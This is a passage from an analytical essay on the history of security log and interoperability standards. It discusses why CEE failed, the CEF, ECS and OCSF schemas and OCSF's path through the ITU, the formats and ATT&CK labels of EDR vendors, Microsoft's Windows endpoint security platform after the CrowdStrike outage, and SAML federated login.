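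Work on CEE had ended by May 2013. MITRE announced that CEE's government sponsor, which it did not name, had decided to fund other priorities. It offered to transfer the specifications and associated intellectual property to anyone willing to continue. The specification never reached version 1.0. One small piece survives in rsyslog, which can still recognise a JSON record by the "@cee:" marker at its start.

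### Why CEE failed

Work on CEE stopped when it lost its funding, but the loss of funding doesn't explain why companies as large as Cisco and Microsoft let it stop. They could easily have paid for a small staff, and at least one of them would probably have accepted MITRE's offer if they had expected CEE to save them much money. The sponsor may also have withdrawn because it saw too little progress, in which case the loss of funding was partly a result of CEE's other problems.

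Slowness better explains the lack of interest. The beta came just over 1,500 days after the white paper, about twice the 774 days that Simcoe found the average IETF standard took from first draft to final revision. The comparison is rough, because a white paper comes earlier in the process than a draft. CEE released its first public architecture document in August 2010 and reached beta 720 days later, which is not unusual. Most of the unusual delay therefore came before outsiders had a specification to comment on.

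Commercial conflict probably caused some of that delay, since Chuvakin described taxonomy, definitions and formats as highly debated. But he also complained repeatedly about waiting for approval, and he thanked MITRE's staff for clearing the hurdles to publication. A government-funded body can be neutral between vendors and still be slow for its own reasons. CEE gained little from starting early, because vendors had nothing to implement until about six years after the work began. In a 2010 post about CEF, Chuvakin recommended CEE to people who wanted a general log format, but only "when we finish it, actually".

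Jordan Sissel, who created the log-processing program Logstash, criticized CEE on technical grounds in 2012 because it described several encodings and required none. MITRE's design supports his point. If one product writes CEE records only in XML and another reads them only in JSON, both can follow the specification and still be unable to exchange records. A conformance test would have had to certify each combination separately.

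Still, this was probably not the main problem. A program can convert XML to JSON if both use the same field names and meanings, and agreeing on those meanings is the hard part. IDMEF required a single encoding and also failed. OCSF, the schema that later gained the most support, does not prescribe a storage format either. Sissel's criticism mattered more for early adopters, who needed one simple format they could implement in an afternoon, as they could with CEF.

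Nobody forced vendors to adopt CEE, and this may have mattered more than its encodings. Chuvakin hoped that the US government would force them. In June 2011 the US standards agency NIST published plans for the Event Management Automation Protocol, a group of standards centred on CEE. Chuvakin expected it to include common formats for parsing and correlation rules, which would have made it easier for customers to switch SIEMs. A leading SIEM vendor had little reason to want that without pressure from buyers, and the plans never became a purchasing requirement.

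In 2012, Hay warned software makers that adopting a log format before others did could stop their products from working with customers' monitoring systems. He advised them to keep supporting syslog while they explored the alternatives. This was sensible for each developer, but it also meant that everybody waited, which is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

CEE lost its funding, arrived late, left the encoding open and had no buyer backing it, so its failure alone can't show which problem was decisive. It does show that a neutral body, an early start and major vendors' participation are not enough.

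### One failed login in three formats

The rejected password from the syslog example shows what these schemas do. In CEF, it could look like this:

```
CEF:0|OpenBSD|OpenSSH|10.0|login-fail|Failed password|5|rt=Dec 05 2026 10:15:32 UTC src=203.0.113.7 spt=52144 dhost=web01 duser=maria outcome=failure
```

Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, published the Elastic Common Schema (ECS) in 2019. The same event in ECS could be:

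```
{
  "@timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:15:32Z",
  "event": {"category": ["authentication"], "outcome": "failure"},
  "user": {"name": "maria"},
  "source": {"ip": "203.0.113.7", "port": 52144},
  "host": {"name": "web01"}
}
```

And a shortened record in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) could be:

```
{
  "time": 1796465732000,
  "class_uid": 3002, "activity_id": 1, "type_uid": 300201,
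  "status_id": 2,
  "user": {"name": "maria"},
  "src_endpoint": {"ip": "203.0.113.7", "port": 52144},
  "dst_endpoint": {"hostname": "web01"}
}
```

In OCSF, class 3002 means authentication, activity 1 means logon and status 2 means failure. The type number is the class number times 100 plus the activity number, which here gives 300201. The time is in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

Suppose an analyst wants an alert when one address fails to log in to five different accounts within ten minutes. With OCSF, the rule selects class 3002, activity 1 and status 2, groups the records by source address and counts the accounts. The same rule also works for Windows computers if someone has translated Windows event 4625, which records a failed login, into that class.

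The rule is harder to write for CEF because the sender chooses the event's identifier and name. One product may call a failed login "login-fail" and another "4625", so the analyst needs a list of each product's identifiers. CEF has a standard field for the source address but no common vocabulary for what happened. ECS and OCSF both have one, so they come closer to what CEE's taxonomy was meant to do.

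Translation also requires guesses and loses information. The original line has no year or time zone, so the translator has to guess both. If it assumes the wrong zone, a login from London may appear to happen an hour after the event it caused. All three records above also omit the process number 4721, which an investigator might need to connect the failure to other activity on the server. A careful design therefore keeps the original line next to the normalised one, though this takes more storage.

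Translating a log into CEF sometimes requires judgement. CEF has "suser" for the user who acts and "duser" for the user acted upon. When someone fails to log in to Maria's account, her name could go in either field, because the person trying may or may not be Maria. If one translator chooses "duser" and another chooses "suser", a search for "duser=maria" misses the attempts that the second recorded, even though both sets of records are valid CEF.

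### Each analysis tool gets its own schema

After CEE, SIEM vendors continued to normalise logs, each into its own schema. Splunk had a Common Information Model, Google created the Unified Data Model for its security platform, and Microsoft introduced the Advanced Security Information Model for Sentinel in 2021. All three have fields for the facts in Maria's failed login, but the field names differ.

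| Schema | Result | Account | Source address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk's Common Information Model | action | user | src |
| Google's Unified Data Model | security_result.action | target.user.userid | principal.ip |
| Microsoft's Advanced Security Information Model | EventResult | TargetUsername | SrcIpAddr |

The vendors also translate records at different times. Splunk stores the original text and usually applies its field names when someone runs a search. Google translates records as they arrive, and Microsoft supports both methods. Translating on arrival makes later searches faster, but a mistake in a translator affects every record it has already processed. Translating at search time takes more computing for each search, but a corrected translator also works on old records.

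All three schemas helped customers use the vendor's own product well. But a rule written for Splunk's field names has to be rewritten to run on Google's platform, and the two platforms' search languages also differ. The more rules a customer has written, the more work it takes to switch. The schemas may have been good engineering and still have made it harder for customers to leave, but their publication doesn't show that vendors intended to make leaving harder.

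Elastic took a more open approach, publishing ECS under a licence that let anyone use it. In 2023 it agreed to merge ECS with the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises telemetry from software. This fits the prediction that challengers sponsor common schemas, since Elastic was a newer and smaller competitor in SIEM. The approach gave Elastic less control over the field names in its customers' records.

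### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

OCSF began with a schema that Symantec wrote for its own products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Splunk announced OCSF in August 2022. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* lists CrowdStrike, IBM, Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among the other companies involved. Google, Microsoft and Elastic, which had their own schemas, were not among the founders.

The OCSF project describes the framework as a set of data types, a dictionary of attributes and a taxonomy. This division is close to CEE's, and OCSF likewise leaves others to decide how to collect and store records. The main difference was that AWS needed OCSF, because it produces huge quantities of logs that its customers analyse with many different companies' tools. In late 2022 AWS announced Security Lake, a storage service that converts supported AWS logs to OCSF. This gave SIEM vendors that wanted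 to read the data easily a reason to support the schema, much as device makers had once had a reason to write CEF.

Splunk's role is harder to explain with Katz and Shapiro's model, which would predict resistance from one of the largest SIEM vendors. Splunk may have supported OCSF because the schema mostly brings data into its product, while customers' searches and detection rules remain in Splunk's own language. It may also have expected a common schema to arrive anyway and preferred to help write it. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered more, but Splunk's participation shows that a leading vendor will sometimes sponsor a common schema before any major buyer forces it to.

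Within weeks of the launch, former Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker criticized the effort in Cribl's *Three New Standards Compound Security Engineering Challenges* (2022). He noted that a group of vendors led by Exabeam had announced a rival Common Information Model at the same conference, and that both competed with a third effort, the Cloud Security Notification Framework. He argued that vendors had no incentive to make customers' data portable and predicted that they would drift back to their existing formats, except for new products without an installed base. Cribl sells software that translates and routes logs, so it benefits when formats differ, but Heudecker's argument follows the same logic as the two-vendor game.

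His prediction that the enthusiasm would fade was wrong about participation. VentureBeat reports that OCSF had grown from 17 companies to 800 contributors from more than 200 organisations by August 2024. In March 2026 Rod Wallace, who led the foundation of OCSF at AWS, reported over 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations in AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Contributors had increased by about 60%, while the number of organisations had hardly changed. These figures measure participation in writing the schema. Product tests would be needed to show how many products write good OCSF records.

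OCSF also has CEF's problem with custom fields. Vendors can extend the schema, and a translator can put anything that doesn't fit into an object called "unmapped". This makes OCSF easier to adopt, because vendors don't have to wait for the project to define a field. But if two vendors put the same fact in "unmapped" under different names, their customers have to write a translator for it again.

OCSF moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2024. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, presented the move as a chance for the industry to converge on how it manages security data. Companies such as Google and Microsoft got a more practical benefit, since OCSF no longer belonged to a project launched by two competitors. OCSF's maintainers still decide what goes into the schema, and the foundation can't make anyone use it. The arrangement makes OCSF less dependent on a single sponsor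 than CEE was.

### OCSF at the ITU

Symantec had taken its schema to the ITU three years before OCSF existed. ITU's *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019), or X.icd-schemas, was a proposal supported by the United States, China Mobile and Symantec. After OCSF launched, ITU's *Revised baseline text for X.icd-schemas* (2023) changed the draft to match the new schema. Governments often look to ITU standards when they write their own rules, so approval could give OCSF the kind of government backing that CEE never received.

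The ITU has two ways of approving a standard. It originally assigned X.icd-schemas to the faster one, which relies mainly on a short online comment period. The draft is now on the traditional route, which gives governments more control. A group of experts must first "determine" that the text is ready. The ITU then consults its member states, and a later meeting can approve the text only if no member state present opposes it.

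Wallace wrote that ITU members had unanimously supported OCSF in December 2025 and that ratification was due by June 2026. But ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of the meeting does not list X.icd-schemas among the texts that the security group approved or determined. Two weeks before the meeting, Broadcom, which by then owned Symantec's business, had sent the group *Revised baseline text and work program changes for X.icd-schemas* (2025). The support Wallace described may have been agreement on those changes, which would fall well short of ratification.

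The June 2026 deadline passed as well. The group had a ninth revision of X.icd-schemas to consider, but ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) again does not list it among the texts approved or determined. Approval was not automatic, since the same meeting declined to approve one of the eleven other drafts that had reached the final stage.

Russia then objected to the draft in *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026), dated 25 August. A revised version followed on 9 September, during the group's meeting in Chongqing. The ITU restricts the document to its members, so the issues are not public. A day after Russia's first submission, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision of the draft in *X.icd-schemas* (2026). The revision would align the draft with version 1.9.0 of OCSF and repair its catalogue of event classes.

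Russia had done something similar in March 2025, when it submitted *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.1221 (X.stie)*, about a draft based on STIX, a language for sharing threat information. The group discontinued that draft in June 2026 and gave the number X.1221 to a different standard, on minimum security controls. The public documents don't give a reason, so it is unclear whether Russia's submission was decisive. OCSF's supporters now have at least one recent example of a widely known security format failing to get through the same group.

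The Chongqing meeting of 7 to 11 September 2026 produced no published decision on OCSF. In early December the ITU (2026) still listed the relevant working party's report only by its title. The group's next full meeting runs from 20 to 29 January 2027. Even if it determines the text then, the ITU must still consult governments before anyone can approve it.

OCSF's supporters also have few allies among the group's regular contributors. Of the 221 written contributions to the December 2025 meeting, about 160 came from China and South Korea and 4 from the United States. Amazon did not join the ITU until that meeting.

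The delay has not stopped vendors from using OCSF, because its licence lets them implement it without the ITU's approval. But it creates a problem for a government that wants to name the standard in a contract. The maintainers released version 1.8.0 in March 2026, with new fields for AI operations among other changes, and by August the ITU's editors were trying to catch up with 1.9.0. Any text the ITU approves will probably describe an older version than the one vendors are implementing. A buyer would then have to decide whether to require the approved version or the current one.

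## Case history: endpoint detection and response

A SIEM analyses records from other companies' products, but an EDR product generates its own. The EDR vendor supplies the program that watches each computer, the service that looks for attacks and the console that security staff use, so it can choose the data formats that connect them without consulting other companies. Since 2011, companies have tried several times to share parts of this work. EDR vendors most readily accepted the attempt that gave attacks common names and did not change each vendor's data format.

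### How one vendor can supply everything

*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Carbon Black, an EDR product that Broadcom now owns. A program called a sensor runs on each computer and streams events to the vendor's cloud, such as a process (a running program) starting or changing a file. The cloud service adds details about the computer and compares the events with rules written by the vendor's experts. A match produces an alert, which analysts can investigate by searching the stored events. If the service recognises a process as malicious, it can also command the sensor to stop that process.

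An intruder who wants a malicious program to survive a restart of a Linux server can add a line to /etc/rc.local, a script that runs when the machine starts. The sensor reports that the file has changed, and one of Carbon Black's rules raises an alert for any change to this file or to two related startup folders. A new way of breaking in won't evade the rule, because the rule doesn't depend on how the intruder got permission to edit the file. But an administrator who edits the script for a good reason sets off the same alert. Partly because of rules like this, one large Carbon Black customer received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day over a week.

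Carbon Black's system handles about 1,500 events for every alert, so a customer that copies only the alerts into its SIEM leaves more than 99.9% of the records with the EDR vendor. A common format for alerts would therefore cover very little of the data an EDR product collects.

Building the whole chain doesn't require a large company. *SafeGuard* (2026) describes a sensor, a server and response commands made entirely from open-source parts. Its detection module is separate from the rest, so somebody could in principle replace it with a better one. A commercial vendor could divide its product in the same way so that customers could buy the sensor and the detection from different companies, but it would then have to compete for each sale separately.

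The operating system's maker is the one outside party an EDR vendor can't avoid. Sophos' *Endpoint security ecosystem* lists five drivers that Sophos runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Two intercept file and process activity, two intercept network activity, and the fifth loads early in startup. Windows requires a vendor to have such an early-loading driver before it can register its product as endpoint protection and switch off Microsoft's own Defender.

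The lack of a shared format hardly matters to a customer with a single EDR product. If a company has 10,000 laptops from five manufacturers and they all run the same sensor, the records arrive in one format and need no translation. The differences in format become a problem when the company buys a competitor that uses a different EDR product, or wants to change vendors. For example, if an employee opens a document in Word and Word starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, that is unusual enough to be worth searching for, but how to write the search depends on the product.

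| Source of the record | Program that started | Its command line | Program that launched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon | ImageFileName | CommandLine | ParentBaseFileName |
| Microsoft Defender | FileName | ProcessCommandLine | InitiatingProcessFileName |
| Microsoft Sysmon | Image | CommandLine | ParentImage |

Two of these three sets of names come from the same company. An analyst who wants to find every case of Word starting PowerShell has to write a separate search for each set. Analysts also have to write responses separately, because each product has its own command for cutting a laptop off from the network.

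### OpenIOC, osquery and Sysmon

Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, released a format called OpenIOC in November 2011. An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a trace that an intruder may have left on a computer, and OpenIOC describes such traces in XML so that software can search for them. In an example from *OpenIOC* (Gibb and Kerr, 2013), a computer matches if it has a service called "MS 1atent time services" (with the digit 1 in place of the letter l), if the file behind any of its services has "evil.exe" in its name, or if it holds a file named "bad.exe" that is between 4,096 and 10,240 bytes.

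OpenIOC standardised the description of what to look for, but each vendor still decided what its product collected from the computer, how it stored the data and how it reported a match. Dark Reading's *New Lingua Franca For Exchanging Cyberattack Intelligence* (2011) reported that Mandiant wanted security vendors to use the format in their products, but that most early adopters were in government, defence and energy. They had an immediate use for it because they often faced the same attackers and wanted to compare findings. A rival vendor would have had to build support for a format that Mandiant controlled, mainly to make Mandiant's indicators more useful.

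Users soon asked for more features, such as confidence scores and markings to restrict who could see an indicator. *OpenIOC 1.1* (Ross, Shiffer and colleagues, 2013) put these in a separate section where users could "roll their own", and kept only the matching logic the same for everyone. OpenIOC declined even though this design was sensible on the theory that small, extensible specifications last longer. The draft's public repository had its last change in June 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and by then STIX, a broader language, had taken over much of the exchange of indicators.

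Facebook shared the sensor itself. It built osquery to monitor its own computers and released the code in 2014. Facebook's *Introducing osquery* explains that the program presents an operating system as a set of database tables, which an analyst can search in SQL, the usual language for databases. This query lists running programs whose original file is no longer on the disk, a common sign of malware:

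```
SELECT name, path, pid FROM processes WHERE on_disk = 0;
```

The same osquery query worked on Linux and Mac computers, and the security firm Trail of Bits added Windows support in 2016. By the time the Linux Foundation (2019) announced a neutral home for osquery, the project had more than 280 contributors and was used by companies such as Airbnb, Netflix and Uber. Kolide and Uptycs, two of the companies that promised to support the new foundation, sold products built on osquery. Security companies can therefore use a shared sensor and compete on what they do with the results.

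The largest EDR vendors kept their own sensors. osquery gave everyone the same tables and query language, but it left detection rules and response commands to others. It also began as a tool for inspecting the current state of a computer. A query that lists the running processes every five minutes can miss a program that runs for only ten seconds. osquery also has tables that record events as they happen, which narrow this gap, but a vendor that had already built a continuous recorder had little reason to replace it.

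Microsoft's Sysmon, also from 2014, is closer to an EDR sensor. It writes about thirty event types to the Windows event log, according to EventSentry's *System Monitor*. Event 1 records a new process with its full command line, event 3 records a network connection, and event 22 records a DNS query. Because Sysmon was free and its event numbers were public, many security teams wrote detection rules for it, and its format became a de facto standard for people building their own Windows monitoring.

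Sysmon only records events. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* says that the tool doesn't analyse these events or try to hide from attackers, who may therefore notice it and switch it off. It also has no command to stop a process or isolate a machine. A company that used Sysmon still needed a SIEM to search the records and another tool to respond, whereas an EDR vendor sold all of this together.

In February 2026 Microsoft began to build Sysmon into Windows 11. Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11 Builds 26100.7918 and 26200.7918 to the Release Preview Channel* (2026) notes that the feature is off until someone enables it, so most computers probably won't produce Sysmon records. Unlike the older version, the built-in one translates the readable text of each event into the computer's own language, so a script that looks for English phrases will fail on a German laptop. The underlying XML stays the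 same in every language. Anyone who relied on the text has to rewrite their script, because Microsoft can change the format on its own.

### Two alliances for extended detection

Vendors of extended detection and response (XDR) needed records from networks and other sources as well as endpoints, so they could no longer supply all the records themselves. This made a shared schema more useful, and within ten weeks two industry groups were promising one.

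Exabeam (2021), a SIEM vendor, announced the XDR Alliance on 3 August with seven other companies, including the EDR vendor SentinelOne. CrowdStrike (2021), SentinelOne's larger rival, announced the CrowdXDR Alliance on 12 October. According to SC Media's membership lists, Google Cloud, ExtraHop, Mimecast and Netskope had joined both groups, while CrowdStrike and SentinelOne each belonged to only one. This is roughly what the theory of add-ons predicts. An e-mail security company such as Mimecast wants its records to reach as many XDR platforms as possible. The platform owners compete for the same customers, and each wants partners to send data to its own product.

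SDxCentral (2021) reported that even the vendors who advertised open XDR platforms couldn't agree on what the term meant. A customer might reasonably expect to be able to replace any part of an open platform, including the endpoint sensor, but a vendor could call a platform open that accepted data from partners and still required the vendor's own sensor.

The XDR Alliance published a Common Information Model, which defined the names and meanings of fields, and in August 2023 it added open-source specifications for how products connect to one another. Gorka Sadowski, who founded the alliance and worked for Exabeam, said customers wanted to combine the best products without an "integration tax". Exabeam sold software that analysed other vendors' data, so it had a commercial reason to repeat this complaint.

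CrowdStrike, which led one of the two XDR alliances, joined OCSF at its launch in August 2022, ten months after promising a shared schema of its own. The leader of the other alliance, whose Common Information Model competed with OCSF, was not among OCSF's founders.

### Common names for attacks

MITRE had failed to get vendors to adopt CEE, its common log schema, but it did much better with ATT&CK, a common list of attackers' methods that it released to the public in 2015. The list groups methods by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and gives each method, called a technique, a number and a description. T1037.004, for example, is the use of Unix startup scripts to keep malware running, as the intruder did with /etc/rc.local. T1059.001 is the use of PowerShell.

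EDR vendors attach these numbers to their detection rules. Oliver and colleagues write that the labels make alerts easier to explain, because an analyst can look up what the suspected attacker was trying to do. When Word starts PowerShell, all three products in the table above could mark the event T1059.001 without renaming any fields.

Adopting ATT&CK takes a vendor little work because it can label its existing detection rules without rewriting them. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 rules and an expert needs 15 minutes to label each one. Labeling them all would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. If the vendor instead changed its field names to match a common schema, it would have to change the sensor, convert or translate the stored records, and rewrite all 1,000 rules. Its customers would also have to rewrite their own searches.

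ATT&CK's labels are also useful to a vendor whose rivals don't use them, because the vendor can still point its customers to a free public description of each attack. It therefore has no reason to wait for its rivals, unlike the vendors in the two-vendor game, who each waited because adopting a common format alone meant doing the work and getting nothing back. Each new vendor that uses the labels makes them more useful to customers who compare products. MITRE later began to test EDR products against ATT&CK, which gave vendors another reason to use it.

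Vendors could also adopt ATT&CK without making it easier for existing customers to leave. A vendor can label an alert with an ATT&CK technique without disclosing which events the sensor collected or how the detection rule combined them, and the customer can't take the rule to a competitor. CEE would have given event records common field names, which would have been more useful to a customer who wanted to switch vendors.

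Two products can label alerts with the same ATT&CK technique but detect different behavior. One vendor's rule for T1037.004 might watch three startup locations and another's only one, yet both can advertise coverage of the technique. A label also doesn't prove that an attack occurred. Oliver and colleagues point out that many ATT&CK techniques are difficult or impossible to tell apart from normal activity. For example, administrators use PowerShell every day. A buyer who counts the techniques on each vendor's list may learn little about which product will catch an intruder.

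### Microsoft sets the terms on Windows

Microsoft decides how security products get information from Windows, and it also sells a competing product, Defender. In October 2009, while the European Commission was examining its conduct under competition law, Microsoft responded to feedback from security vendors by offering to disclose certain interfaces that its own security products used (Microsoft, 2009).

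In its final undertaking of 16 December 2009, Microsoft agreed to give rivals access to any Windows interface that its own security products called (Microsoft, 2009). It had to document each such interface by the time outsiders could test the first stable trial version of the software. If publishing the documentation would create a security risk, Microsoft could keep it off its public website, but then had to license the interface to security vendors royalty-free.

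These terms gave rivals equal access and left the design to Microsoft. After the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's agreement with the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system. The agreement's wording doesn't clearly support this. The clause on security products doesn't mention the kernel, and Microsoft could apparently have moved every security product out of the kernel as long as it moved its own too and gave rivals the same new interfaces. Microsoft could also end the undertaking from December 2019 with a year's notice.

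The outage began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for the Falcon sensor. CrowdStrike later explained that the update made the sensor read a 21st input value when the rest of its code had supplied only 20. The sensor read memory it shouldn't have, and because that part of the sensor ran in the kernel, Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again at each restart until someone deleted the update file by hand. The update brought down more than 8 million Windows devices, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*. The mismatch was between two parts of CrowdStrike's own software, so a common format for sharing records with other vendors wouldn't have prevented it.

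Microsoft invited security vendors to a summit that September. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reported that customers and vendors wanted more ways to do security work outside the kernel. Vendors then helped design these methods. David Weston, Microsoft's head of Windows security, told CRN in *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that dozens of companies had sent specifications of their needs, some of them hundreds of pages long. Microsoft gave selected vendors a private preview in July 2025. It also required members of its antivirus programme to release updates gradually, so that a faulty update would reach fewer computers before someone noticed.

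The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product can now run as an ordinary program and subscribe to events involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks the system's internal resources). The product can block an event, and Windows can recover if a faulty protection rule causes problems at startup.

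Eight vendors have said when they plan to use the platform. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to use it by the end of 2026, ESET in February 2027, and CrowdStrike and a preview version of Microsoft's own Defender by the end of March. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI promise support in the first half of 2027. These dates don't show how much of each product will leave the kernel. For example, two of Sophos's five drivers intercept network traffic, which Microsoft's description of the first release doesn't mention.

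CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment" the kernel-level protection that Falcon customers already had, which suggests the company will keep its driver. *Ensuring Protection & Compatibility Amid Microsoft's MVI 3.0 Changes*, a notice to users from the security vendor Comodo, explains that Microsoft's new programme rules don't ban kernel drivers. Apple was stricter on the Mac. It introduced an interface for security products in 2019 and then phased out most kernel extensions.

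This case only partly supports the prediction that a platform owner can end a deadlock by insisting on one interface. Microsoft did insist on the early-startup driver, and vendors who wanted to replace Defender complied. On the larger question of the kernel, it has used persuasion, and vendors seem willing to adopt the new interface alongside their old drivers. The platform took 798 days from the summit to general release, slightly longer than the average IETF standard in Simcoe's study, though Microsoft had to build and test working software in that time, while an IETF working group only has to agree on a text.

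Only Microsoft can change the platform, so it isn't an open specification. Like Apple's interface, it also lets each vendor choose its own record format.

### Did EDR need a common format?

One reading of this history is that EDR failed to standardise. More than a decade after vendors began selling the products, a customer who switches still has to rewrite searches, detection rules and response scripts. The other reading is that EDR didn't need a standard, because vendors competed to build better sensors and buyers benefited.

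The second reading is persuasive for the category's early years. Chuvakin noted in 2013 that the products differed in what data they collected, when they collected it and where they analysed it. Nobody knew which approach would work best. If a committee had fixed a list of events then, a vendor that discovered malware hiding in a new way might have had to wait for the committee before it could record the evidence in the standard form. A vendor with its own format could update its sensor and its cloud service together.

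A vendor also gets many of the benefits of a common format within its own customer base. Oliver and colleagues used 102 million alerts from Carbon Black customers to find command lines that repeatedly caused false alarms. They grouped nearly identical command lines, and 1,638 groups accounted for more than half of the alerts. Their system could filter out 82% of false alerts while wrongly dismissing at most 0.1% of malicious ones. It worked at this scale because the customers' sensors all reported to one company in one format. The team includes Broadcom employees writing about their own product, but they also compared their method with others on a public dataset.

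The same result gives an advantage to vendors that already have many customers. A new company with a better idea for filtering alerts wouldn't have 102 million of them to learn from. If customers could export their alerts in a common format, several could share them with the new company, and it wouldn't have to write a translator for each EDR product.

Competition on sensors also can't explain why the products use different names for the same facts. CrowdStrike Falcon, Defender and Sysmon all record which program started, its command line and the program that launched it. Sysmon calls the launching program "ParentImage" and Defender calls it "InitiatingProcessFileName", but the choice of name doesn't affect how many attacks a product detects. Vendors could have agreed on names for perhaps thirty such basic fields and kept their own formats for everything new.

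The work of switching vendors depends mostly on how many detection rules a buyer has written itself. A company with 200 of its own rules might need two hours to rewrite and test each one, or 400 hours in all. A company that relies entirely on the vendor's rules avoids almost all of this work. This may be why so few buyers demanded a common format, even though the largest and most skilled security teams had good reason to want one.

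EDR therefore did well without a shared sensor, and an early attempt to impose one could have done harm. It lacked a common way to export the basic records, and the vendors who could have supplied one had the least to gain from it. OCSF now has an event class for process activity, which any EDR vendor can use for its exports. This came nine years after the category got its name, and the companies that pushed for it were largely those that store and analyse other vendors' records, such as AWS and Splunk.

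## Case history: identity federation

An EDR vendor can build every part of its product, but a federated login needs software at two organisations, which often buy from different vendors. Login software vendors therefore began work on a common format in January 2001, and by March 2005 most of the large ones had agreed on SAML 2.0. Microsoft held out until October 2008, when it announced that it would support SAML 2.0, including the US government's profile, a set of rules that narrows the standard's options.

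### One login, step by step

Suppose Maria works for an engineering firm and wants to book a flight through another company's travel service. Her firm is the identity provider and the travel service is the relying party. Their administrators have already exchanged files containing the address of each login system and the key for checking its signatures. OASIS, the consortium behind SAML, describes the login in a technical overview, and the times below follow its sample messages.

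1. Maria opens the travel service. It finds no login session for her browser, so it stores the address of the page she wanted.
2. At 9:21:59 the service sends her browser to the firm's login page with a numbered request, here r-48.
3. The firm's identity provider asks for Maria's password, unless she has already logged in that morning. The travel service never sees the password.
4. At 9:22:05 the identity provider writes an assertion about Maria, signs it and places it in a hidden web form. Her browser sends the form to the travel service.
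5. The travel service checks the assertion, starts a session and returns Maria to the page she wanted, if her account has permission to see it.

A shortened assertion, without some of its wrapping tags, could look like this:

```
<Assertion ID="a-71" IssueInstant="2026-12-05T09:22:05Z">
  <Issuer>urn:example:engineering-firm</Issuer>
  <Signature>...</Signature>
  <NameID>maria@firm.example</NameID>
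  <SubjectConfirmationData InResponseTo="r-48"
      Recipient="..." NotOnOrAfter="2026-12-05T09:27:05Z"/>
  <Audience>urn:example:travel-service</Audience>
  <AuthnStatement AuthnInstant="2026-12-05T09:22:00Z"/>
</Assertion>
```

The two companies' systems don't contact each other during this login. Maria's browser carries both messages, so the travel service has to consider that someone may have altered, stolen or reused the assertion on the way. The rules for browser logins that OASIS (2005) published with the standard include several checks against this.

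| What the travel service checks | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The firm's signature matches the assertion | Maria changes her name to the finance director's |
| The recipient and audience are the travel service | A dishonest parking service that Maria also uses passes her assertion on |
| The five-minute limit has not expired | A thief uses an old copy |
| The assertion answers request r-48 | An attacker plants the answer to a different request in Maria's browser |
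| Nobody has used assertion a-71 before | Someone submits the same assertion twice |

The checks work only if both systems use the same fields with the same meanings. If the firm's software wrote the time limit under another name, the travel service wouldn't find it and would have to refuse the login. Maria wouldn't be able to book her flight and would complain the same morning. A SIEM that misreads a field may miss an attack without anyone noticing, so vendors of federation products hear about incompatibility much sooner than vendors of log software do.

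### Why buying one product was not enough

Companies could buy single sign-on software, which lets staff log in once for many applications, before SAML existed. The products usually recorded a login in a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser returns only to the internet domain that set it. Each vendor had its own way of carrying the login to another domain. According to a draft overview quoted in Cover Pages' *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML)*, a company therefore had to use the same product as its trading partners to extend single sign-on to them.

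A company can choose one product for its own offices but usually can't choose for its partners. Suppose five products are equally common and a manufacturer has 20 suppliers. Whichever product the manufacturer buys, an average of 16 suppliers will use a different one.

Translators are also less attractive here than for logs. Changing the format of an assertion breaks its signature, so the translator has to sign the new version itself. The travel service must then trust the translator's signature for every employee of the engineering firm, and anyone who breaks into the translator can log in as any of them.

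### Passport and the Liberty Alliance

Organisations did not need to agree on a format if they all used the same identity provider. Microsoft acquired the login service Passport when it bought Firefly in 1998, and began licensing it to outside websites the next year, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2007). A visitor to eBay could log in with a Passport account, and Microsoft would check the password and tell eBay who the visitor was.

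Passport had 200 million users by December 2001, Metz reported in *Microsoft and the Liberty Alliance* (2001), but many of them had not chosen it as a way to log in to other companies' sites. They had accounts because Microsoft used Passport for its own services, such as Hotmail. An eBay spokesman later said that only "a pretty small percentage" of eBay's users regularly signed in with Passport.

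Merchants objected because they feared that Microsoft would come between them and their customers and might one day charge a fee on each sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft bails on Passport* (2004). Privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accused Microsoft of keeping a sign-in history for each user that its privacy policy did not mention. Microsoft settled in August 2002 and agreed to have outside professionals certify its security programme every two years.

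Sun Microsystems, one of Microsoft's main rivals, announced the Liberty Alliance on 26 September 2001. Fisher (2001) reported in *Sun Unveils Open Alternative to Passport* that Sun had assembled the group within 60 days and that its members included Bank of America, General Motors and American Airlines as well as security vendors. The alliance wanted an open specification that would let many companies act as identity providers. Bank of America's chief information officer said incompatible login systems were among the bank's biggest impediments to doing business, a complaint that would have applied even without Passport. Out-Law's *Sun leads Alliance to challenge Microsoft Passport* also lists eBay, Passport's best-known customer, as a member.

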